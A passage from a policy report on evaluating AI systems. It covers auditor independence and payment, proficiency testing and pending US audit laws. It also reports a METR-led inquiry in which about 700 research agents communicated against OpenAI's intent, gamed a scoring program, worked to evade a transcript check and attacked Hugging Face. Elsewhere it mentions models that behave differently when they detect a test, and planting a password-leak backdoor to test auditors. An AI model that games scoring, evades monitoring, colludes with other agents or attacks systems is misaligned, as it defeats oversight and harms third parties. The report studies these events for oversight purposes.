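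With a small benchmark, the suggested split would make comparison very difficult. A benchmark of 100 questions might leave 25 for the final score. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25), or 10 percentage points, and the expanded uncertainty is 20 points. Two testers who drew different sets of 25 could report scores 28 points apart and still have an acceptable Eₙ. They would do better to tune on fewer questions or agree on a larger benchmark.

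### Which safeguards suit AI models

Common procedures transfer well from chemistry to AI testing because institutes can copy test software exactly, whereas two laboratories never have quite the same instrument. A coordinating body could require its members to use one scoring program and exchange full logs. It could also send every important test to two institutes, as the OPCW does with samples, if the company gives both access.

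An institute can also keep a model with public weights as a reference sample. If it runs this model before each new evaluation and the score suddenly changes, the fault is probably in the test set-up. With a closed model, the company may change how it runs the model without telling anyone. The Network warns in its guidance that providers can offer the same model with different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Companies could help by preserving the exact version that an institute tested, so that another institute can check a disputed result, as the OPCW's spare portions allow.

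Giving testers a problem with a known answer is harder. The OPCW knows what is in its samples because it arranges their preparation. A coordinating body could do something similar by training a small model to leak a password when a prompt contains a certain phrase, then asking each institute to find the fault. It should also include some unaltered models, to catch institutes that report faults that do not exist. A false alarm from a chemist could lead to an accusation against a country, and one from an AI tester could delay a safe product. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, though, so success would show only basic competence.

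Unlike chemicals, models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Agents in the third exercise sometimes remarked that they seemed to be in a simulation, and one carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life. The Network advises evaluators to report such remarks, but notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Two institutes could therefore agree on how a model behaves in tests and both be wrong about how it behaves elsewhere.

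The OPCW can publish the names of the seven chemicals after a test because the next samples can contain different ones. AI testers also have to replace questions that companies have seen, but each replacement weakens the comparison with earlier models. They could keep a small secret set unchanged to compare results across years, but every institute that holds a copy raises the risk of a leak. Canada's institute recommends publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons.

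Speed is another difficulty. The OPCW's latest test ran from October to March, and the IAEA needs years to qualify a laboratory, while important AI models appear every few months. A coordinating body should therefore approve institutes for their methods and staff rather than for a score on one test, and run short exercises whenever methods change.

Suspension is effective at the OPCW because the organisation decides who receives its samples. The International Network's coordinator does not control access to models, so it could do little more than leave an institute's results out of a joint report. Licensing evaluators would require a government or another body with that authority. The OPCW's rule on explaining errors is easier to adopt because members could agree to it themselves. Singapore's institute did much the same in 2024, when it shared its code, found the faults and published both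 scores.

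## Choosing and paying auditors

The OPCW decides which laboratories receive its samples, so a country under inspection cannot pick the one most likely to clear it. By contrast, an AI company that wants an audit usually picks and pays its own auditor. Auditors who hope for more work then have a reason to please the company, so a network of auditors can fail even if every member is competent.

### How a company can shop for a pass

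Suppose that four auditors are qualified to judge AI systems, and that each would wrongly pass a certain unsafe system with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent and the company may try all four, the chance that at least one passes the system is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.

If someone else picks one auditor at random and the company has to accept the result, the chance of a pass stays at 0.2. A company that can try several auditors has a better chance because it needs only one of them to pass it, just as DARPA funded rival teams because it needed only one to succeed.

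None of these auditors is dishonest. The company only has to keep quiet about the failures, but this makes every certificate less informative. Suppose that 30 per cent of all systems are unsafe and that each auditor passes a safe system with probability 0.9. Under random assignment, the share of certified systems that are unsafe is

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent. If companies can try all four auditors, almost every safe system eventually passes, but so do 59 per cent of the unsafe ones, and the share rises to 20 per cent.

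Competition for clients can make this worse. If one auditor becomes more lenient to win business and passes the unsafe system with probability 0.5, the shopping company's chance of passing rises to 0.74. Under random assignment it rises only to 0.275, and the lenient auditor wins no extra work.

If the auditors all use the same methods, they will tend to make the same mistakes. This reduces both what a company gains by shopping for an auditor and how well random assignment protects the public. Making companies disclose every audit they begin is a simple partial remedy for shopping, although they could still sound out auditors informally before hiring one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent shopping, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell an audit that relied heavily on the company's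 own information from a more thorough one. These levels would help where a company shops for a narrower audit instead of a more lenient auditor.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a debt is to be repaid in full. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, many of which contained risky mortgages. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, the bank could go to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Investors trusted the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed. The US government had formally designated these agencies, but this did not prevent the problem.

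The crisis had many causes, and the collapse alone doesn't prove that the method of payment biased the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies with more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

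An auditor can also overlook a client's problems to protect its income from other services it sells that client. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limits the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. The act also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted the law to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not agree. Public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

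### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors could lose their certificates for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

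The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
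- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with these checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants in the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a made-up figure would not attract attention.

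| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both systems. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed system than at the others, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

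About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary. This result is less certain than the one about honesty. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also influenced the estimate. It drops to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

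The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, probably because they had most to fear. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was only slightly too high.

### What the experiment can and cannot show

Every reformed plant received all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the reforms separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If auditors receive more money but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money without auditing more carefully. If somebody checks their work but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps auditors win clients.

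The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the ordinary system also became more accurate after the engineers had checked one of their plants, which suggests the checks had some effect of their own. A coordinating body that copied only the central payment should not expect an 80 per cent improvement.

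Repeat checks could work similarly for AI tests if the company keeps the exact version of the model. They are harder to apply to a judgement about how seriously managers take safety. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor could discourage them from reporting a problem that others had missed. An accurate report will also have less effect if nobody can penalise the company, as Gujarat's regulator could.

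The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. It ran for only two years, and they warn that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it does with AI companies.

### A proposal for AI auditors

The proposal that Kalkar and colleagues published in November 2026 has many of the same features. It concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies with a licence or official designation to assess AI systems against set criteria. The process would have six parts:

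1. **Designation.** An oversight body that does no evaluations itself would decide which organisations qualify, and for what work. Approval to assess AI tutors in schools would not cover tests of hacking skill.
2. **Fees.** A law would make companies pay in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale. The fund's administrator would have its own governance, with no seats for companies or IVOs.
3. **Assignment.** IVOs would bid by submitting evaluation plans. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject inadequate plans, then compare the cost of the rest. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.
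4. **Payment.** The administrator would pay in stages, for example after data collection and after the final report. IVOs would earn no more for a favourable result, and no more for finding extra faults.
5. **Quality review.** The oversight body would re-examine some evaluations at random, along with the most important ones and those that attract credible complaints. An IVO would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense, and could lose its designation for serious or repeated failures.
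6. **Appeal.** An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and a panel of other IVOs would review disputed findings. A protected reserve would pay for the panel, so neither the company nor the original evaluator could block it.

Evaluators could also conclude that they had too little evidence to decide. Without that option, a company might pass by withholding the evidence that would have made it fail.

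A committee can match evaluators to specialised work better than the random draw in Gujarat could, but people can lobby a committee. A good combination would be for the committee to shortlist qualified IVOs and a lottery to pick one. The proposal also puts the fund's administrator inside the oversight body. Governing the two separately would help, but a scandal or a hostile government could still damage both at once.

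Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the necessary institutions do not exist yet. All four work at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and also belong to private organisations in the field, so they may have some stake in a larger market for evaluations. This possible conflict of interest is no reason to dismiss their design, which would stop evaluators from choosing their own clients.

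### Two precedents for the money

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing ways of funding independent work. The PCAOB and the Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation, are useful comparisons because industry helps to pay for both.

| | PCAOB | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Supervises the auditors of public companies | Studies the health effects of air pollution |
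| Source of money | Compulsory fees from public companies and broker-dealers | The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry |
| Protection from funders | The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget and fees | Independent committees assess projects separately from the sponsors and from each other |

Compulsory fees suit audits better, because a company that dislikes a finding cannot withdraw its money. The institute's arrangement suits shared research, such as work on better test methods, where the government and companies both want a reliable answer and no single company passes or fails. Public money also makes the institute less dependent on industry.

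The PCAOB is only a partial precedent. Its fees pay for supervising auditors, but companies still hire their own auditors. The audited party hired its auditor directly in every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013. American drug regulation comes closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want. Drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and they cannot take a rejected drug to a rival agency. But the FDA is a government regulator, and running a similar system through dozens of small private evaluators would be much harder.

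Companies could voluntarily set aside money in a trust to pay auditors. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms, with an initial $130 million to cover six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, so Meta cannot simply stop paying a member it is unhappy with. But the board still needs Meta to add more money from time to time.

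### Cost, delay and the shortage of experts

Large AI companies could easily afford the fees. In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed a similar common fund, to which each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies, with capital spending of between $19 billion and $100 billion, would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie thought comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads (an invented figure), even the smallest of these contributions would support about 20 specialists.

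A company that rents its computing power may report little capital spending while training very large models, so a fee based on total AI spending would be harder to avoid than one based on capital spending.

Koivula and Tlaie's fund would also be voluntary, and they suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could start it. They cited the Forum's AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management. But the Forum now manages that fund itself, which shows how easily such a safeguard can be dropped when no law requires it.

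Delay is a more serious problem. If the committee allows ten working days for bids, five to choose an IVO, five for the company to object, 20 for testing and ten for the company to respond, the process takes 50 working days, or ten weeks. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a newer model might be out before the audit of the last one is finished.

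Evaluators already get too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work and, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, ended up with four days. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that 20 days are often necessary. A committee could save time by assigning evaluators to companies a year or more in advance. That would cut the hypothetical timetable to 30 working days, since only the testing and the response would remain. The evaluators could also learn about each company before a release, and the committee could still rotate them every two or three years.

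The shortage of experts will take longest to solve. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI, and far fewer can test for specialised risks such as biological weapons. If three teams are qualified and two have ties to the company, the committee has no real choice. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. For example, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on Californian AI policy by Marta Ziosi and twelve others, records that one author has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI.

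A rule against any connection between evaluators and the company they evaluate would exclude many of the best evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues support a narrower rule that bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to regulate. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and company staff often think alike about AI risk, and could therefore overlook the same things.

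Higher pay should attract more AI evaluators. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than the researchers needed, partly because it paid better. But those auditors were already certified, whereas AI evaluators may need years of training. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for training and for new organisations.

They also want IVOs to assess how employers, schools and other organisations use AI, because everyday harms are more common than catastrophes and a field built around AI companies may never develop ways to study them. This is a good reason to train a wider range of evaluators. But while experts are scarce, a compulsory system should probably begin with frontier models, where a missed danger could affect the most people.

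### What the rules require

American rules on AI audits have advanced quickly, but the Illinois and California laws both leave the choice of auditor to the company.

| Rule | Status | Must companies have an audit? | Who approves auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Nobody in advance |
| California SB 813 | Law, with designation rules due by 2028 | No | A state agency |
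| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | Only by their own promise | Nobody |

Illinois was the first state to require AI developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. But the company chooses its auditor, and nothing in the audit provisions stops it from replacing a strict one the following year.

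The audit is also limited to checking whether the company has complied with the Act, including the duty to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass honestly. The company must publish the auditor's report, but it may first remove trade secrets and sensitive security details if it describes and justifies the cuts.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

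California took the opposite approach. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, creates a process for designating IVOs but does not require anyone to hire one. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designation and procedures for withdrawing it. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the amount does not depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

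Companies have little reason to volunteer for audits under SB 813. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a recognised standard would count as relevant evidence but would not settle the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators were probably right to drop this, because companies would have chosen their own certifiers, and a certificate from a lenient one would have helped them in court.

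The FRONTIER AI Act would make assessments compulsory and license the assessors. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a bipartisan bill for very large developers, and it was still a proposal in October 2026. Licensing could keep out incompetent evaluators, but the history of credit ratings suggests that it achieves little if companies can shop around among licensed evaluators. A separate federal draft from June would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might persuade more organisations to take on the work, but it would also weaken their incentive to be careful.

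The White House Accord applies soonest, since its signatories are to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. NPR quotes its wording as "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company could apparently keep this promise by hiring someone to test its models, without letting anyone examine its security or management. Kalkar and colleagues call the Accord self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification. But Illinois's audits are more than a year away, and evaluators could gain experience in the meantime.

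### How evaluators pay their way

METR's refusal to take payment from AI companies avoids part of the problem. But NPR reports that METR acknowledges its work with unreleased models and its partly free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Publishing these ties helps readers judge METR's work but doesn't remove the ties.

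Donations have supported METR better than some people expected. Koivula and Tlaie warned in July 2025 that philanthropy was too unpredictable and too small to sustain independent assessment, but donors committed $71 million to METR in half a year. The fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would have collected less than that in a year from even the largest company. However, donors may prefer a well-known organisation to several new ones, and they can lose interest, so a coordinating body that needs ten competent evaluators should not assume that philanthropy will pay for them all.

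Commercial firms have begun to enter the field. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership in which evaluators from Accenture, a large consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic. Accenture can recruit and train people much faster than a small nonprofit, and it would easily survive the loss of one evaluation contract. But it also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither firm's press release mentioned this potential conflict of interest.

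Nobody has shown that this affected an evaluation, but Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, and the same reasoning applies to joint sales work. It is unclear whether Illinois's ban on financial interests covers such a partnership, because the Act does not define the term.

A coordinating body could improve auditing without a new law. It could ask companies to report every auditor they approach and every audit they end early, and ask auditors to list all their other business with the company. If a few companies agreed, it could also assign their auditors by lottery, pay the auditors from a common account and have its own staff repeat a fifth of the tests.

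## Recognising a failing network and rebuilding in-house capacity

A coordinating body can repeat a fifth of its auditors' tests only while it employs people who know how to run them. It can lose them without noticing, because reports still arrive and members still attend meetings. The body should therefore choose measures of failure at the start, while everyone is on good terms, and decide then what it will do if the results are bad.

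### Six signs and how to measure them

The time limits in this table are only suggestions, and a body that works on urgent problems may want shorter ones.

| Sign | Measure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Members do no work | Share of members that delivered a promised piece of work in the past year | Give each member a named task, and end its membership if it fails to deliver twice |
| No published output | Share of planned outputs published on time, and number of outside users | Publish a schedule, with a short public summary where the details are secret |
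| Slow answers to urgent requests | Median and longest time before a qualified person starts work | Agree contracts in advance, keep people on call and hold surprise drills |
| Disagreements nobody can settle | Number still open after 30 days | Name one person who decides, and record the other side's reasons |
| Findings nobody must act on | Share of serious findings that get a written answer within 30 days | Require the company to fix the problem or explain why not, and name an authority to tell if it does neither |
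| A centre that cannot judge what it receives | Share of planted errors that its reviewers catch | Hire reviewers who have run such tests, and have them rerun a sample |

All these measures can mislead. A defence laboratory that is on call for biological tests may do nothing for a year and still be worth having, so the body should list its reserves separately and test them with drills. Counting publications encourages trivial reports, so the number of outside users matters too. Members who never disagree may not be checking each other's work.

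Averages can hide the most important case. If a body answers five urgent requests in 1, 1, 2, 2 and 30 days, the median is only two days, but the 30-day request may have been the one about a dangerous incident.

Planting errors takes some care. A staff member could copy a genuine test report, delete the record of a failed run or change the number of attempts, and add the copy to the reports awaiting review. Reviewers should know that this happens occasionally, and someone must withdraw the altered copy afterwards so that nobody relies on it.

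### Missing evidence about the NIST consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Its AI Safety Institute Consortium started work in January 2024 with about 200 organisations and grew to about 280. The consortium looks like a clear case of idle members and missing output. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments by May 2026.

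Missing records are weak evidence of failure, since members could have been doing useful work in private, and they did publish some work. In January 2025, about 140 experts attended a consortium workshop on the tools that AI agents use, such as web search and programs that run code. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, lists seven ways to classify these tools and develops two in detail. One sorts tools by what they let an agent do. The other sorts them by whether the agent can change things or only read them, and whether it works in a trusted environment.

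A developer could use either scheme to explain to customers what an agent can do. Still, two schemes are a modest result for seven months' work by such a large group, and the participants did not choose between them. Even if every expert came from a different member, only half the members would have taken part.

NIST itself supplied better evidence of a problem. Its *AI Consortium FAQs* said in July 2026 that activities should "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that they had slowed down or stopped. The same page restricts members' public statements about the consortium to one fixed paragraph and requires them to clear opinion articles with NIST, which could limit what the public learns about the consortium in future. But these restrictions come from a 2026 amendment to the members' agreements, so they explain the earlier silence only if the original agreements had similar terms.

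The May 2026 reorganisation gave the consortium a broader purpose, including the adoption of American AI, and divided its work among six task groups. Outsiders will find some groups easier to judge than others. One group is to write early drafts of testing standards for private standards bodies, and another is to produce templates for documenting AI models and datasets. Anyone can check whether a standards body takes up a draft or a company uses a template. A third group is to share insights about chemical and biological security, but outsiders may never know whether it has done so.

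If 280 members split evenly, each group would have about 47, far more than the six to eight that Provan and Kenis suggested for shared governance. Each group will therefore need a coordinator and a smaller team to do the writing. NIST admits organisations with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis, which does little to match the number of members to the work.

There have been signs of activity since the restart. In October 2026 CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. Members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with monitoring and containing agents, gave feedback on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, from November, reports that NIST still plans to convene that group,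 but the road map it describes was probably written before the October practices came out, because it treats them as a future document.

The public evidence therefore shows some output, a pause and a restart, but not what most members did. Feedback on a government draft is useful, but it is more consultation than joint research. NIST could answer much of the criticism by publishing a page for each task group that lists its members, its next product and the due date.

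### The hollow state

A network can publish on time and still fail if nobody at its centre can tell good work from bad. In *Governing the Hollow State* (2000), Brinton Milward and Keith Provan, who ran the four-city study of mental health networks, describe a "hollow state" that pays for public services but leaves most of the work to contractors, charities and other outside organisations. Its officials arrange contracts instead of managing the people who do the work. If the contractors hire subcontractors, several organisations may stand between the official responsible for a service and the people who use it.

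Milward and Provan did not think such a government must fail, especially if funding was stable and control passed through few layers.

In *Sharing Power* (1993), the political scientist Donald Kettl argued that contracting can work if the government is a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. A smart buyer of hacking tests would specify which tools the model gets and how many attempts it may make. It would notice if a firm had chosen easy tasks, and it would read the logs to see whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test software broke.

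Checking does not require the buyer to repeat everything. Suppose that 5 per cent of a contractor's results are wrong. If the buyer reruns 20 results chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

With 45 reruns, the chance rises to 0.90. A few skilled people could do this for many kinds of test, as long as the company keeps the model available.

AI is harder to judge than most things a government buys, such as street cleaning, which a city can check by looking at the street. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, while recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Rost's wider conclusions depend on one person's ratings of six oversight arrangements, and he presents them as hypotheses. But a buyer who has never seen a model behave differently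 under test is unlikely to ask a contractor whether theirs did.

Kettl's remedy is also hard to maintain. People who are good at testing usually want to run tests, and may leave for a contractor if their job is only to read other people's reports. A body that wants to keep them should let them run some tests, even where a contractor would be cheaper.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an example of a powerful regulator that depends on the experts of the companies it regulates. It has long let people in the aircraft industry check designs on its behalf, because it could never employ enough engineers to check everything. Under a system it introduced in 2005, a manufacturer could choose which of its employees did this work, while the FAA supervised the programme as a whole.

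Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development.

In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also recommended that the FAA review whether the office that supervised Boeing had enough experienced engineers. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

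The House transportation committee's 2020 report focused on conflicts of interest. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf perceived potential undue pressure. It also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. Hiring more experts would not have helped in those cases, because the FAA's existing experts had already seen a problem.

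The FAA might not have prevented the crashes even if it had done all the work itself. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived a better-staffed office too. A special committee that advised the transportation secretary in 2020 supported continued delegation.

Congress also kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and it may not delegate work on certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. A coordinating body for AI could similarly keep any new kind of test in-house until its own staff understand it. But it would probably lack the FAA's power to stop a product from going on sale, which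 few AI bodies have.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

METR and Redwood Research's inquiry at OpenAI is a good test of what a small outside team can do in an emergency. The last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July 2026. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms 16 days later, on 29 July, and the team started work that evening. It published its findings on 26 August.

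The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI extended their stay from two days to six, which mattered a great deal because on the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, less than a quarter of the final number.

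METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many had impossible tasks, a fault that affects an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets in the benchmark. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring program, which led to the attack.

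The agents put much of this work into getting around a transcript check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never installed. This is a strong reason for test designers to remove impossible tasks before giving tests to persistent agents.

The investigators were unusually open about the gaps in their evidence. To estimate how much activity they had captured, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and that their data covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. With a sample of 100, a figure near 95 per cent has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

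The investigators were less sure of their AI agents' analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an act it described was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident they would have detected any.

The agreed scope excluded some of the most important matters, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would work. It also excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

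The inquiry shows that three capable people can establish the basic facts in about a month if the company cooperates. It says little about how they would manage with a company that did not. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing, the investigators kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. (The wider problem of auditors who depend on a company's goodwill came up in the discussion of how to pay them.)

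A coordinating body could make the next inquiry faster and broader by agreeing the terms with companies before an incident. The terms should cover preserving evidence. OpenAI sensibly deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, but investigators then could not query it. An agreement could require the company to keep a sealed copy for supervised experiments. The body should also have a second team in reserve, since METR is small and two companies could have incidents in the same week.

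### Whether a government testing centre avoids these problems

CAISI employs its own testers, so it should be less likely to lose its in-house capacity. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it test models before and after release and work in classified facilities. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards. CAISI's count of evaluations can't be compared directly with UK AISI's total of more than 30 models, because one model can have several evaluations.

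That is a lot of testing for a centre with so little money. FedScoop reported that in June 2026 Representative Obernolte proposed raising the centre's budget to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because it was too early to know exactly what the centre would need. The centre could help its supporters by publishing a costed plan.

The leadership of the Commerce Department's testing centre has also been unstable. A director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

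Reports differ on who now directs the staff. The October plan was to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a report relayed by CNA, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press only that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to one of its offices informally. Hindustan Times later reported in *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* that Cairncross was leaving his post, so the staff may already have lost one of their two intended supervisors.

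Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It might also give CAISSI's findings more influence, since an official with access to the president's advisers can warn them directly. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a test result, but if reporting lines are informal, outsiders will struggle to tell who asked for a change to a result or why.

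The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That now looks too broad, because the incident practices came out in October and on 24 November the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that AI gives its user.) But both documents are guidance on methods, which does not replace reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress had asked in August why the centre no longer published such reports.

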